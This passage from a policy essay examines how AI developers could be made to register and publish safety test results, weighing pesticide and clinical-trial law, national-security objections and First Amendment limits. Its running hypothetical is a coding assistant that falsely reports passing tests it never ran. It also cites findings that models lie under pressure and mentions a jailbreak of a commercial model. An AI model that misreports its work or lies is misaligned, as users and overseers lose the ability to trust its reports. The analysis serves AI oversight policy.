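### Registering trials and reporting the results

Pesticide law gives the public access to the studies that a company submits. But a company can still run several studies and emphasise the favourable ones. Medicine has done the most to prevent this.

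A 2007 American law requires sponsors to register most clinical trials beyond the earliest stage on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. Leading medical journals expect registration before anyone enrols. The entry states what the trial will measure, so readers can tell if the sponsor later reports something else. Results are normally due within a year of the final measurement for the main outcome, although a sponsor can get more time if regulators haven't yet approved the product. Under a rule in force since January 2017, sponsors must also upload the trial protocol and report results from newer trials even if the product never reaches the market.

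Compliance was poor at first. *Compliance with Results Reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov* (Anderson and colleagues, 2015) examined 13,327 trials that were probably subject to the law and had ended between 2008 and 2012. Sponsors had reported results on time for 13% of them, and for 38% by September 2013. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) examined 4,209 trials due under the 2017 rule. Sponsors had reported results on time for 41% of them and at some point for 64%, leaving 1,523 without results. The clearer rule seems to have helped, although the two studies selected their trials differently.

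The later study also found that companies were considerably more likely to comply than universities and other sponsors outside government. This qualifies the worry, raised by NIH's experience with open access, that companies would comply less readily than academics. Drug companies have departments that handle regulatory paperwork, and they need the regulator's goodwill for their next product. AI developers also have such departments, but under current American law they do not need a regulator's goodwill for their next product.

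Penalties can't explain much of the improvement. The law allows fines of $10,000 a day, before adjustment for inflation, but the Food and Drug Administration did not send its first formal notice of noncompliance until April 2021, more than 13 years after Congress passed the law. NIH can withhold grant money from sponsors, yet in 2022 a government inspector general found that about half of a sample of 72 NIH-funded trials had not met the requirements. NIH had kept funding new research by some of the people responsible.

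In the coding case, the company would register its test before running it, listing the number of tasks (1,000), the scoring method and the main measure (the share of false reports). It would then have to publish the 12% even if it disliked the result. Registration would also make the 3% more credible. If the company had tested the retrained model on five sets of tasks and reported only the set with the lowest rate, outsiders would see five entries and one result, and would know to ask about the other four. The company could still keep its training change and transcripts private, because the law requires summary results, not the underlying records.

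The medical timetable would be much too slow for AI, because a developer may have replaced a model within a year of testing it. An AI rule would need to require developers to publish results on the day of release, or within a few weeks of the test for a model the company uses only internally.

### Announcing studies to the European food regulator

The European Union went further in 2019, after a dispute over Monsanto's weedkiller glyphosate. In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified it as probably carcinogenic, but the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that it was unlikely to cause cancer. EFSA had relied partly on industry studies that the public couldn't read. More than a million people signed a petition to ban glyphosate and change how regulators obtain their evidence.

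Several people asked EFSA for the studies, including four members of the European Parliament who wanted the methods and results of the cancer research. EFSA refused, citing the companies' commercial interests. In March 2019 the EU's General Court annulled the refusals in two cases, *Tweedale v EFSA* and *Hautala and Others v EFSA*. European law presumes an overriding public interest in disclosing information about emissions into the environment, and the court held that this rule covers studies of a sprayed chemical's effects. A coding assistant does not release chemicals into the environment, so someone who wanted the AI Office's copy of a model report could not rely on this rule and would have to prove that the public interest in disclosure outweighed the company's commercial interests.

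The legislation is a more useful model. Since March 2021, a company that commissions a study to support an application for a food-related product, such as a pesticide or an additive, must notify EFSA of the study's title, scope and planned dates, and so must the laboratory. If the company leaves the study out of its application without a good reason, EFSA treats the application as invalid, and the company faces a six-month delay after it supplies the study. EFSA publishes the studies that support applications, but companies can ask it to keep manufacturing processes confidential, except for information relevant to assessing safety.

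If the company argued that its assistant was safe because of new training, the details of that training would be relevant to assessing safety, and an AI regulator with the same exception might refuse to keep them secret. FIFRA protects manufacturing processes more firmly, so legislators would need to choose between the two rules.

The double notification works because food and pesticide companies often send their studies to outside laboratories. AI developers, however, do most of their testing themselves. Independent evaluators could confirm the tests they ran, but nobody outside a developer would know about 1,000 coding tasks that its own engineers ran.

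### Which parts would work for AI

The pesticide and food laws can keep a product off the market. If a new AI model would bring in $100 million a month, a six-month wait like EFSA's would cost its developer $600 million in sales, compared with a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation under SB 53. None of the American laws and bills described so far requires a regulator to approve a frontier model before its release, so a duty to register tests would be enforced by fines that a large developer could easily pay. Government buyers could add some pressure by refusing to count any test that the developer had not registered in advance.

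FIFRA's payment rules depend even more on approval, because they apply when a competitor relies on a study to register its own product. Like the cost-sharing rules in European chemicals law, they would suit a required safety test better than a method.

Pesticide makers also follow standard protocols, so officials know which studies to expect and can compare products. There is no accepted test for misreporting by AI assistants. One developer might report a 12% rate on hard tasks and another a 2% rate on easy ones, yet the second assistant could be worse. Until a safety institute publishes standard tasks, a registry would be most useful for comparing what a company planned with what it reported.

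A registered chemical also stays much the same for decades, so a 15-year-old study can still be worth paying for. AI developers change their models every few months, and sometimes in between without announcing it. They also test constantly, and if every automated run needed a registry entry, the important results would be hard to find. Clinical trial law exempts the earliest trials, and an AI law could similarly cover only the tests a company uses to decide whether to release a model or rely on it internally. Because the company would choose those tests, it would need to name them before seeing the scores.

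The US Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) imposes a simpler duty that requires no approval process or list of standard tests. A company that obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical presents a substantial risk must tell EPA immediately, whether or not it was looking for that risk. Health and safety studies under TSCA generally do not qualify for confidentiality, apart from details such as manufacturing processes. In 2005 DuPont agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects to settle claims that it had withheld information about PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon.

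A similar rule for AI would cover the 12% if the company's own engineers were using the assistant to check security software, and it would apply on the day they found the fault. Unlike SB 53's incident reports, it would cover faults that appear only in testing. But a company that never ran the 1,000 tasks would still have nothing to report. Pesticide law avoids this problem by requiring the company to run the tests before it can sell the product.

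## National security and the spread of capabilities

Publishing AI safety research might endanger national security. Critics warn that it could make models more powerful, help attackers defeat safeguards, or help a foreign competitor catch up. These objections apply to different kinds of research, so a good reason to withhold one paper may be irrelevant to another.

### Safety techniques that make models more powerful

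Capability spillover is the use of published safety research to make models more powerful as well as safer. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which began as a safety technique. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the first model is then trained to give answers that the second would score highly. This helped turn systems that only continued text into chatbots that people would pay for, and the profits led to more research on capabilities.

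This is good evidence that spillover can be large, but it is a weaker argument for secrecy, because several companies wanted to build useful assistants and one of them might soon have found a similar method anyway.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tried to measure how much safety and capability overlap. They gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score based on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. They then compared the models' capability ranking with their rankings on various safety benchmarks. A correlation of 100% means that the two rankings match, 0% that they are unrelated, and −100% that one is the reverse of the other. On every safety benchmark, a higher score means a safer model.

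| What the benchmark rewards | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising everyday ethical norms | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Not repeating the user's opinion back | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

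The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so a safety benchmark that correlates with them at around 80% is mostly another capability test. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined have this problem. A company could train a larger model and present its higher TruthfulQA score as progress on safety, which they call "safetywashing". On some other safety benchmarks, more capable models do worse, partly because they know more. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which may count as less safe than GPT-2 because GPT-2 could not design a weapon at all.

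These correlations are only indirect evidence about spillover. Capable models tend to score well on many safety tests, but this does not show that publishing a safety technique makes models more capable. To find out whether the training change in the coding case improved general ability, the company would have to test the same model before and after retraining.

Even that could miss an important gain. Suppose an assistant works through a project of ten coding tasks, and a single false test report ruins the result. If false reports are independent and it misreports 12% of tasks, its chance of completing all ten without a false report is 0.88^10, or about 28%. At 3%, the chance is about 74%. The retrained model may know nothing new, but it is much more useful for long projects, including AI research.

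Later studies suggest that more capable models are not always safer. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, measured honesty separately from accuracy. The researchers asked each model neutral questions to establish what it believed, and counted a lie when the model contradicted that belief under pressure. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 87.3%) but less honest (−59.9%). *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) also notes preliminary reports that more capable agents are easier to attack or misbehave more.

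In the coding case, if the assistant correctly answers a neutral question about whether it ran the tests, its false reports are a problem of honesty, and publishing the fix may add little to a rival's capabilities. If the assistant has lost track of what it did, the fix probably improves how it handles long tasks in general.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), published by independent researchers in July 2026, gives reason for caution about all such figures. The researchers examined up to 22 models on four safety benchmarks for AI agents. One benchmark asks a model to judge whether records of an agent's work are safe. Scores on a broad knowledge test had a 71% correlation with balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, but only a 16% correlation with success at recognising the safe ones. The latter correlation had been 85% when the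 researchers had tested just nine models. They describe their results as exploratory, and the samples are small, but a correlation that changes this much is a weak basis for policy.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) would pay only for safety projects whose measured correlation with capability falls below a threshold. Officials could use the same rule to decide which methods are harmless to publish, but the result would depend on which models and which metric they chose. A rule that excluded every method with some commercial use would also exclude the training change.

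### Research that helps attackers

Attackers gain most from research on how safeguards fail. This objection is different from the one about spillover, as jailbreak resistance shows. *Safetywashing* found that jailbreak resistance is only weakly related to general capability, so publishing a better defence should do little to make models more powerful. But a paper that explains which defences fail, and how, could still be dangerous.

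The danger of publishing details of a flaw often falls once the flaw is fixed. In June 2026, Amazon's chief executive reportedly told the Treasury secretary about a jailbreak in Anthropic's Fable 5 model. By the end of the month, Anthropic said it had put in place a safeguard that blocked the jailbreak, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). A detailed paper would have been much more useful to attackers before the safeguard was in place than after. Security researchers who find flaws in ordinary software often tell the manufacturer privately and publish once there is a fix or a deadline has passed.

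Delaying publication works less well for open-weight models, because a developer cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded. It also fails if other companies' models have a similar weakness and those companies have not been told. But permanent secrecy would leave defenders with less information, and the negative correlations suggest that they cannot count on greater model capability to solve the problem.

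*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) raises the less obvious concern that some techniques for making models do what their operators want could also help a malicious operator. A criminal using the coding assistant to write an attack program would prefer the retrained version, because it would report honestly whether the program worked. The paper accepts that such techniques may still be worth using if they reduce the risk of losing control more than they increase the risk of misuse. It asks researchers to include a short assessment of this trade-off in technical papers, which a journal or funder could easily require.

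The 12% rate is much less useful to attackers than a jailbreak. Someone who knew that the assistant sometimes skipped security tests might look for flaws in its customers' software, but those customers could rerun the tests once they knew. If the company needed two weeks to replace the faulty version, security would be a good reason to delay publishing the rate for those two weeks, but no longer.

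### Research that helps a foreign competitor

A government might accept some spillover among its own companies and still object to helping another country's. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, identify four dangers when rivals such as the United States and China work together on AI safety:

- The work advances dangerous capabilities everywhere.
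- It helps one rival more than the other.
- It reveals sensitive information, for example about a country's digital infrastructure.
- It gives one side a chance to do harm, such as hiding a backdoor in shared software.

The last danger is smaller with publication than with a joint project, because readers of a paper do not get access to its authors' systems. The other three dangers remain, and publication also does not require the other side to offer anything in return.

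How much a paper helps a competitor depends on how far behind the competitor is and how much work the paper saves it. The measured gap varies with the test and can change with each major model release. If a hypothetical Chinese developer is eight months (about 35 weeks) behind American companies, a published training method that saves it two weeks of work shortens the American lead by at most two weeks. If a law forced American companies to publish 20 such methods a year, the savings could add up to 40 weeks, which is more than the entire lead.

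The real effect would probably be smaller. A large developer works on many problems in parallel, so saving two weeks on one of them may not let it release its next model any sooner. American companies would also speed up by learning from one another's papers. Still, the calculation suggests that the objection about helping foreign competitors is weak against publishing a single safety result and much stronger against a law that makes companies publish all their methods.

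Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and shared protocols to be the easiest areas to share, and shared infrastructure and evaluation methods to be harder, though not impossible. Verification covers ways to check a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it. Shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, consist mostly of what both sides already know. An evaluation, however, can reveal a way to improve a model. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks, and some developers now build that instruction into their products.

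In the coding case, a standard definition of a false test report would be a protocol and easy to share. The 1,000 tasks would be an evaluation, but on a subject with no obvious military secrets. A competitor might train on them, which would be welcome if it made its assistant more honest. The training change falls outside these categories. Bucknall and colleagues do not assess training methods as an area for cooperation, and they cite reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example of spillover. Their conclusions therefore support publishing the rates and the test more than publishing the training method.

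### What American export controls cover

The main American rules are the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations. They cover goods, software and "technology", which roughly means the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Sending controlled technology abroad counts as an export, and releasing it to a foreign national inside the United States can count as one too.

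However, the regulations have long excluded most unclassified information that is available to the public without restrictions, such as journal articles and open web pages. They also exclude fundamental research if its results are the kind scientists ordinarily publish and the researchers have not accepted certain limits on publishing them. If the company posted a paper about its training change on its website, the rules would normally not cover the paper.

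The same exclusion does not cover confidential sharing. Before privately sending unpublished details to an evaluator with foreign staff, or to the UK AI Security Institute, the company would have to check whether the rules controlled that technology for the countries concerned. They might well not, but if they did, the company could need a licence to show the method to a few trusted people, even though it could publish the method to everyone, including the Chinese government, without one. A government that wants companies to share hazardous research carefully should give safety institutes and approved evaluators a clear exemption.

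In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls on AI models themselves. After the report of the Fable 5 jailbreak, officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and a second model, Mythos 5. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, arguing that a narrow weakness did not justify removing the models from public use. The administration then imposed the controls. Anthropic had no way to block only foreign users and its own foreign employees in real time, so it cut off public access everywhere, as Lau and colleagues recount.

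On 26 June the Commerce Department let about 100 vetted American companies, federal agencies and national laboratories use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June but reserved the right to reconsider. Members of Congress from both parties had asked for the legal basis of the decision.

The episode concerned access to working models, so it does not show that the government can stop a company from publishing a fault rate or a training method. It also did not change the exclusion for published research. The Commerce Department could try to narrow that exclusion, but restricting what scientists publish would raise free-speech problems that restricting a commercial service may not.

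The indirect effect on publication could be more serious. A report of a weakness triggered the suspension, and a company that has seen this happen to a competitor may prefer not to publish weaknesses in its own models. Suppose a model earns $100 million a month and a three-week suspension costs $70 million. If publishing a weakness adds a 1% chance of a suspension, the expected cost is $0.7 million, more than the $0.5 million in lost sales assumed earlier for publishing the 12%. White House officials first said that the models could return only if Anthropic guaranteed that nobody could bypass its safeguards, which security experts thought might be impossible. Under that standard, honest research on safeguards would always produce grounds for a ban.

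Anthropic has since begun work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on shared standards for rating the severity of jailbreaks. If the government adopted similar standards, companies could publish a minor weakness without fearing the same response as they would for a major one.

### Sorting research by hazard

The main reply to all three objections is to judge each piece of research separately, instead of publishing or withholding a whole project. In the coding case, the company could divide its work as follows:

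| Material | Main concern | Reasonable release |
|---|---|---|
| The 12% and 3% rates | Attackers target software written with the faulty version | Publish once the repaired version has replaced it |
| The 1,000 tasks and scoring code | Developers train their models to pass the test | Publish most of the tasks and hold some back |
| The transcripts | They may expose weaknesses in the assistant's monitoring | Remove those passages, or show the full set to vetted readers |
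| The training change | Competitors get a more useful assistant | Publish the general principle now and the details later |

Vetted readers, such as the evaluators and institutes that already receive confidential reports, can verify the 3% figure, but showing them the fix does not spread it to other companies' products.

The company should not be the only judge of what is too dangerous to publish. It expects to earn $5 million more by keeping the training change secret, and the threat of Chinese competition gives it a convenient reason to do so. The review panel that Navaie proposes alongside his disclosure ladder could decide instead. Its rules require whoever wants secrecy to justify it, and an incomplete written case is a reason to refuse the restriction.

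A company could name China as a possible misuser of almost any method, so these rules should also require the panel to ask what new ability the method would give the foreign competitor. The company could answer partly by testing the model's general ability and its performance on long projects before and after the training change. *Safetywashing* found that verbal arguments were a poor guide to which safety benchmarks tracked capability, so a panel that relied on intuition alone would probably overestimate the risk of some methods and underestimate the risk of others.

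A time limit also makes secrecy easier to accept, but the right length depends on the material. A short delay in publishing a jailbreak protects people while the developer repairs its model, but delaying a safeguard leaves people exposed because other developers go on selling models without it. Suppose each of the company's five rivals has an assistant that does one million coding tasks a month and misreports test results in 12% of them. If all five would have adopted the training change immediately and cut that rate to 3%, a six-month delay would cause 2.7 million extra false test reports (5 × 6 × 90,000). Google DeepMind also reportedly embargoes some of its papers for six months, though nobody outside the company knows how many safeguards the embargo covers.

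If a foreign developer lacks a safeguard, some of the harm would cross borders, since businesses elsewhere may use its assistant or software written with it. The United States faced a more dangerous version of this problem in the early 1960s. According to Bucknall and colleagues, it shared basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation with the Soviet Union, because both countries would be safer from accidental escalation. The early devices were simple enough for American officials to explain without revealing sensitive details of the weapons. The company could similarly share what it learned if it can explain why its old training rewarded false test reports without handing over its training data.

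## Compelled speech and the First Amendment

The First Amendment protects a company's right to publish its research and limits the government's power to force it to publish, which courts treat as compelled speech. This objection is a more serious threat to a disclosure law than a trade secrets claim. A company that proves the government took its trade secrets normally gets money, but one that proves unlawful compulsion can stop the state from enforcing the law.

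### Three levels of review

The result usually depends on which test a court applies. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three:

- **Strict scrutiny** is the default when the government dictates what someone must say. The law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass.
- **Intermediate scrutiny** applies to commercial speech, such as advertising. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary.
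- ***Zauderer* review** applies to commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial". The law must be reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome, and most laws pass.

The third test is named after Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer whose newspaper advertisement invited women injured by a contraceptive device to sue its maker. The advertisement said that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but not that they might still owe court costs. Ohio disciplined him for the omission, and in 1985 the Supreme Court held that the state could require him to disclose the possible costs. He had to add one accurate fact about his own service to an advertisement he had chosen to run.

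*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) concerned pregnancy centres that oppose abortion. California required licensed centres to post a notice saying that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion, and giving a telephone number. The Supreme Court held that the law probably violated the First Amendment. The notice was accurate, but it advertised the state's services rather than the centres' own, and the Court said that abortion was anything but uncontroversial.

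The 12% rate of misreported tests is much closer to the court costs in Zauderer than to the centres' notice. But courts have since treated less charged subjects than abortion as controversial. Sokhansanj and Arnold report that in 2019 the Ninth Circuit upheld a warning about phone radiation, but that courts struck down cancer warnings for the weedkiller glyphosate and the chemical acrylamide because scientists disagreed about the risk.

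### Reports on hate speech and misinformation

In 2022 California passed AB 587, which made large social media companies report to the attorney general twice a year. They had to state whether their terms of service defined categories such as hate speech, misinformation and foreign political interference, and provide any definitions, along with the number of posts they had flagged and acted on in each category. Each violation carried a penalty of up to $15,000 a day. X Corp., which owns the platform X, sued over the law.

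California called the law a transparency measure and said that a company without a policy on hate speech could simply report that it had none. The trial judge applied *Zauderer* and let the law stand, but the Ninth Circuit reversed him in September 2024. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, Judge Milan Smith (2024) wrote that the reports would reveal a company's opinions on bitterly disputed questions, such as whether a post about election fraud is misinformation. He wrote that a platform's existing terms might be commercial speech, but that its opinions about those terms and its reasons for them are a different kind of speech.

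The court also rejected the idea that information becomes commercial because customers might use it. On that reasoning, a state could make a company disclose its managers' political affiliations. The court applied strict scrutiny and blocked the reports on the listed categories. California had not argued that the law could survive that standard. The court left open whether the state could still require companies to disclose their terms and describe how they enforce those terms.

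The blocked provisions included the statistics because companies had to sort the numbers into the state's categories, so a law that requires only numbers could still be blocked. Smith suggested requiring companies to publish a sample of removed posts without any explanation as a less intrusive alternative, though he didn't say whether such a law would be constitutional. In the coding case, companies would publish some of the transcripts and let readers judge them.

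### xAI's challenge to the training data law

California's AB 2013 requires less contentious information. Since January 2026, developers of generative AI systems available to Californians have had to post a high-level summary of their training data, covering twelve topics that include the data's sources, its approximate size, and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. The law does not require developers to disclose model weights, system architecture or full datasets, as the law firm Jones Walker notes.

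Suppose the training change in the coding case consisted of adding examples written by another model to teach the assistant to report test results honestly. The company would have to disclose that it used synthetic data and describe in general terms how its datasets serve the product's purpose. This would give competitors a hint about the method, but not enough detail to reproduce it. If the company had rewritten its scoring code instead, the summary would probably reveal nothing about the change. The summary would not include the 12% or 3% figures in either case.

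xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued in December 2025. It argued that AB 2013 compelled speech, took its trade secrets and was too vague to follow. It also claimed that California was trying to influence what its models say by exposing the data behind them. Consumers, it added, care less about datasets than about "how an end-product performs the tasks it is given", as National Law Review quotes the complaint. That would be an awkward argument to repeat in a case about the 12%, which measures exactly that.

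Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law in March 2026. According to extracts from his order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between AI models; a customer might want to know, for example, whether a model had trained on medical data. xAI had quoted a remark about biased data as evidence of a political motive, but the remark came from a labour federation that supported the bill, not from a legislator.

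Bernal would not apply *Zauderer*, however, because the Supreme Court has rarely applied it outside cases about misleading advertising. He chose intermediate scrutiny and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. He still saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI could win later, for instance by proving that the summaries were of little use to consumers or that California had required more disclosure than it needed.

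On appeal, xAI wants strict scrutiny and California wants the most lenient test, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which usually argues for stronger speech rights, supports relaxed review for laws that give people accurate information about commercial products. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that a Ninth Circuit panel heard the case on 18 November 2026 and seemed sceptical of xAI. The panel cited the court's recent rulings on drug prices and climate disclosure. Judges' questions don't reliably predict their decisions, and the climate ruling supports California only in part.

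### What the climate ruling allows

California passed two climate disclosure laws in 2023. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions, and SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million to publish a report on their financial risks from climate change. Business groups sued over both. On 9 November 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled on whether to block the laws while the case continues, and it treated measurements very differently from predictions.

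Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains the court's reasoning. A company's own emissions, and those from the energy it buys, are facts that matter to investors, so the court treated them as commercial speech, applied intermediate scrutiny and let the reporting go ahead. Emissions by suppliers and customers concern other people's conduct, so the court applied strict scrutiny and found the duty to report them probably unconstitutional. The risk reports also failed because they would make companies predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and judge how climate change should affect their strategy, within a framework the state had prescribed.

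With the earlier Ninth Circuit cases, the pattern is fairly clear:

| What the company had to disclose | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| That a phone in a pocket might exceed radiation guidelines | *Zauderer* | Upheld |
| Its own greenhouse gas emissions | Intermediate | Allowed for now |
| Emissions by its suppliers and customers | Strict | Probably unconstitutional |
| Its financial risks from climate change | Strict | Probably unconstitutional |
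| How it defines and handles hate speech and misinformation | Strict | Blocked |
| The risk that its service exposes children to harmful content | Strict | Blocked |

Judge Mark Bennett, one of the three judges, would have blocked the emissions reports as well. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* reports that Bennett, who had also sat on the X Corp. panel, argued in his partial dissent that information does not become commercial speech merely because investors might find it useful. If the Supreme Court adopted his view, a state would have to tie a fault rate closely to a sale.

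The majority also rejected California's justification that it wanted to prevent misleading environmental claims, because the state had not shown that companies routinely made them. A state defending an AI disclosure law would need better evidence, such as examples of customers who relied on a developer's claims and were harmed as a result. The history of tobacco and oil companies in California's expert report would help explain why the legislature acted, but it is not evidence about AI developers.

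### SB 53 and the executive order

No known lawsuit challenges SB 53's disclosure rules, perhaps because most large developers already published nearly all of what they require. xAI's lawsuit is the first constitutional challenge to a state AI transparency law to reach a federal appeals court, according to Swift (2026). Transformer reports that a broad free speech victory for xAI could also threaten SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws, while a victory on trade secret or vagueness grounds would be less likely to do so.

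The federal government may also challenge state laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, including any that may compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The order can't change what the First Amendment means, and any state law that violated the Constitution was already open to challenge.

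The order calls for the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would override state ones, so it does not oppose disclosure itself. That standard and the FRONTIER Act would face the same constitutional tests as state laws, because the First Amendment binds Congress as well as the states.

Even a weak challenge can delay a law for a long time. According to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026), Governor Newsom signed the climate-risk law in October 2023, and the Ninth Circuit suspended it in November 2025. The trial court still had not made a final ruling three years after he signed it, and a developer could release several generations of models in that time.

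### Fault rates and safety frameworks

A duty to report the 12% and the 3% should be the easiest to defend. Each figure is a count of what the company's own model did, much like a count of the company's emissions. If the model is on sale, the figures also help customers decide how carefully to check its work. If the company uses the model only internally, the link to a sale is weaker, and the state would probably have to rely on investors' interests, a justification Bennett would not accept.

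The wording of a required disclosure matters more than the number in it. "The assistant reported that software had passed tests the assistant never ran in 120 of 1,000 tasks" is a factual statement, but "The assistant deceived its users in 12% of tasks" is arguable, because a model that lost track of its work did not deceive anyone in the ordinary sense. A law that made companies count "deception" could recreate the problem with AB 587's statistics. The state would do better to define the event to be counted and let the company add its own explanation.

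The company could still argue that judges should treat this disclosure differently. Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that judges may be more wary of disclosures that make a product look harmful than of those that explain how it works, though this is not a formal rule. The 12% figure makes the assistant look bad. But emissions disclosures can also embarrass a company, and the Ninth Circuit allowed those.

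Advertising would strengthen the state's position. If the company promoted its assistant as honest about test results, a duty to add that it misreports 3% of them would resemble what Ohio required of Zauderer. That duty might be upheld even if courts limited his case to misleading advertisements. But a company could easily avoid a duty triggered by advertising by no longer making claims about honesty.

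Safety frameworks combine facts and opinions. Suppose the company's framework says that it runs the 1,000 tasks before every release and retrains any model that misreports more than 5% of them. This statement describes an existing policy, so it might count as commercial speech under the X Corp. ruling. If the company also had to explain why 5% is acceptable, it would be disclosing its reasons, which the court protected more strongly.

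SB 53 requires both kinds of information, because a framework must describe thresholds and safeguards, and a company must justify any material change. California could reply that testing a coding assistant is not a political subject like hate speech. That seems right for most of a framework, but passages describing which requests the model refuses would be closer to content moderation. Drafters should put the duties to disclose facts in separate provisions so that those duties can survive if a court strikes down the rest.

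### Opinions on catastrophic risk and full research papers

A requirement that companies give an opinion on catastrophic risk would be the hardest to defend after the climate ruling. A company can count 120 false reports using a scoring rule, but estimating the chance that false reports will contribute to 50 deaths requires predictions about customers, attackers and future safeguards, and two honest experts could differ a hundredfold. The company would also have to use the state's definition of catastrophe, and the Ninth Circuit has twice objected to making companies describe their views in the state's terms.

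SB 53 is less vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than a law demanding a fresh opinion, because its transparency reports summarise assessments that companies have already made. But AB 587 also covered existing policies, and the challenge to it still succeeded. California would have a stronger purpose in defending SB 53, since preventing mass deaths is more compelling than informing social media users. It would still have to explain why less intrusive measures, such as requiring test results or running its own tests, would not be enough.

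The court suggested alternatives to the climate-risk law, including regulating emissions directly. By the same logic, a state might find it easier to ban the sale of coding assistants that misreport more than 3% of test results than to make developers say how dangerous they think misreporting is. Companies that sue to avoid disclosure might also oppose such a ban.

Scholars and judges disagree about how far this protection should go. In *Colorado’s Mandatory Social Media “Warning Labels” Are Unconstitutional* (2025), on the Technology & Marketing Law Blog, law professor Eric Goldman treats a Colorado law on health warnings for young social media users as state censorship. A judge had applied strict scrutiny because the law made platforms "opine" on users' health. On the other side, 28 scholars and civil society groups joined a brief supporting California's AB 2013, according to the Surveillance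 Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026). The two laws are different enough that a court could reasonably block Colorado's and uphold California's.

Besides the two rates, a full research paper on misreporting would include a theory of why the model misreports, a judgement about which experiments matter and perhaps a warning about future systems. Its readers would mostly be scientists, not customers. A court would probably treat much of the paper as ordinary, fully protected speech, and the state could hardly argue that it needed the theory to inform buyers. Requiring the release of training code instead would not avoid the problem, because another federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code.

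A narrower law could require the company to fill in a table, much as clinical trial sponsors do, listing the number of tasks, the scoring rule and the result for each version. The public would not get the researchers' interpretation and rivals would not learn the training change, but outsiders would learn of the fault. Free speech and trade secret law are therefore both reasons to require findings rather than methods.

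### Confidential reports

Requiring a company to send information only to a regulator burdens speech less than requiring it to address the public. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), the federal appeals court in Washington rejected an investment firm's free-speech objection to giving the securities regulator a list of its holdings. A confidential report of the 12% would resemble that list.

Confidentiality does much less to help a disclosure requirement survive a First Amendment challenge when the government asks for opinions. The children's privacy law in the table required online businesses to report on whether their services might expose children to harmful content and how to reduce the risk. Businesses had to give the reports to the attorney general on request, but the law kept them from the public. The Ninth Circuit still blocked the requirement in 2024, reasoning that it turned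 businesses into censors for the state, as the think tank AEI recounts.

SB 53's confidential summaries of risk from internal use fall between these cases. The developer must assess danger, but the danger comes from what its own model might do, not from other people's lawful speech. To reduce the risk of a First Amendment challenge, a regulator could ask for test results, incident logs and the share of code that people review, then assess the danger itself.

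### Conditions on public benefits

A company that doesn't want to speak can usually turn down a grant or a contract, so the government has more freedom to attach conditions to benefits than to issue orders. But in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS must adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The government may define what its programme pays for, but it may not use the money to control speech outside the programme.

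An agency that bought the coding assistant could probably require the company to publish the misreporting rate for each version it evaluated, because the figure describes what the agency is buying. Public computing programmes could probably also require open results from the projects they support. If either demanded all of the company's safety research, including work it had done on its own machines, the condition would extend well beyond what was being bought or supported. A duty to declare that AI poses a catastrophic risk would be close to the policy the Court rejected.

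Immunity from lawsuits is a similar exchange. Under the RISE Act, a developer that refused to publish its model card and specification would have the same legal exposure as before. A licence to sell a model is different, because a company that refuses the terms loses its business. If a law made publishing the 12% a condition of that licence, a court would probably examine it much as it would a direct order to publish.
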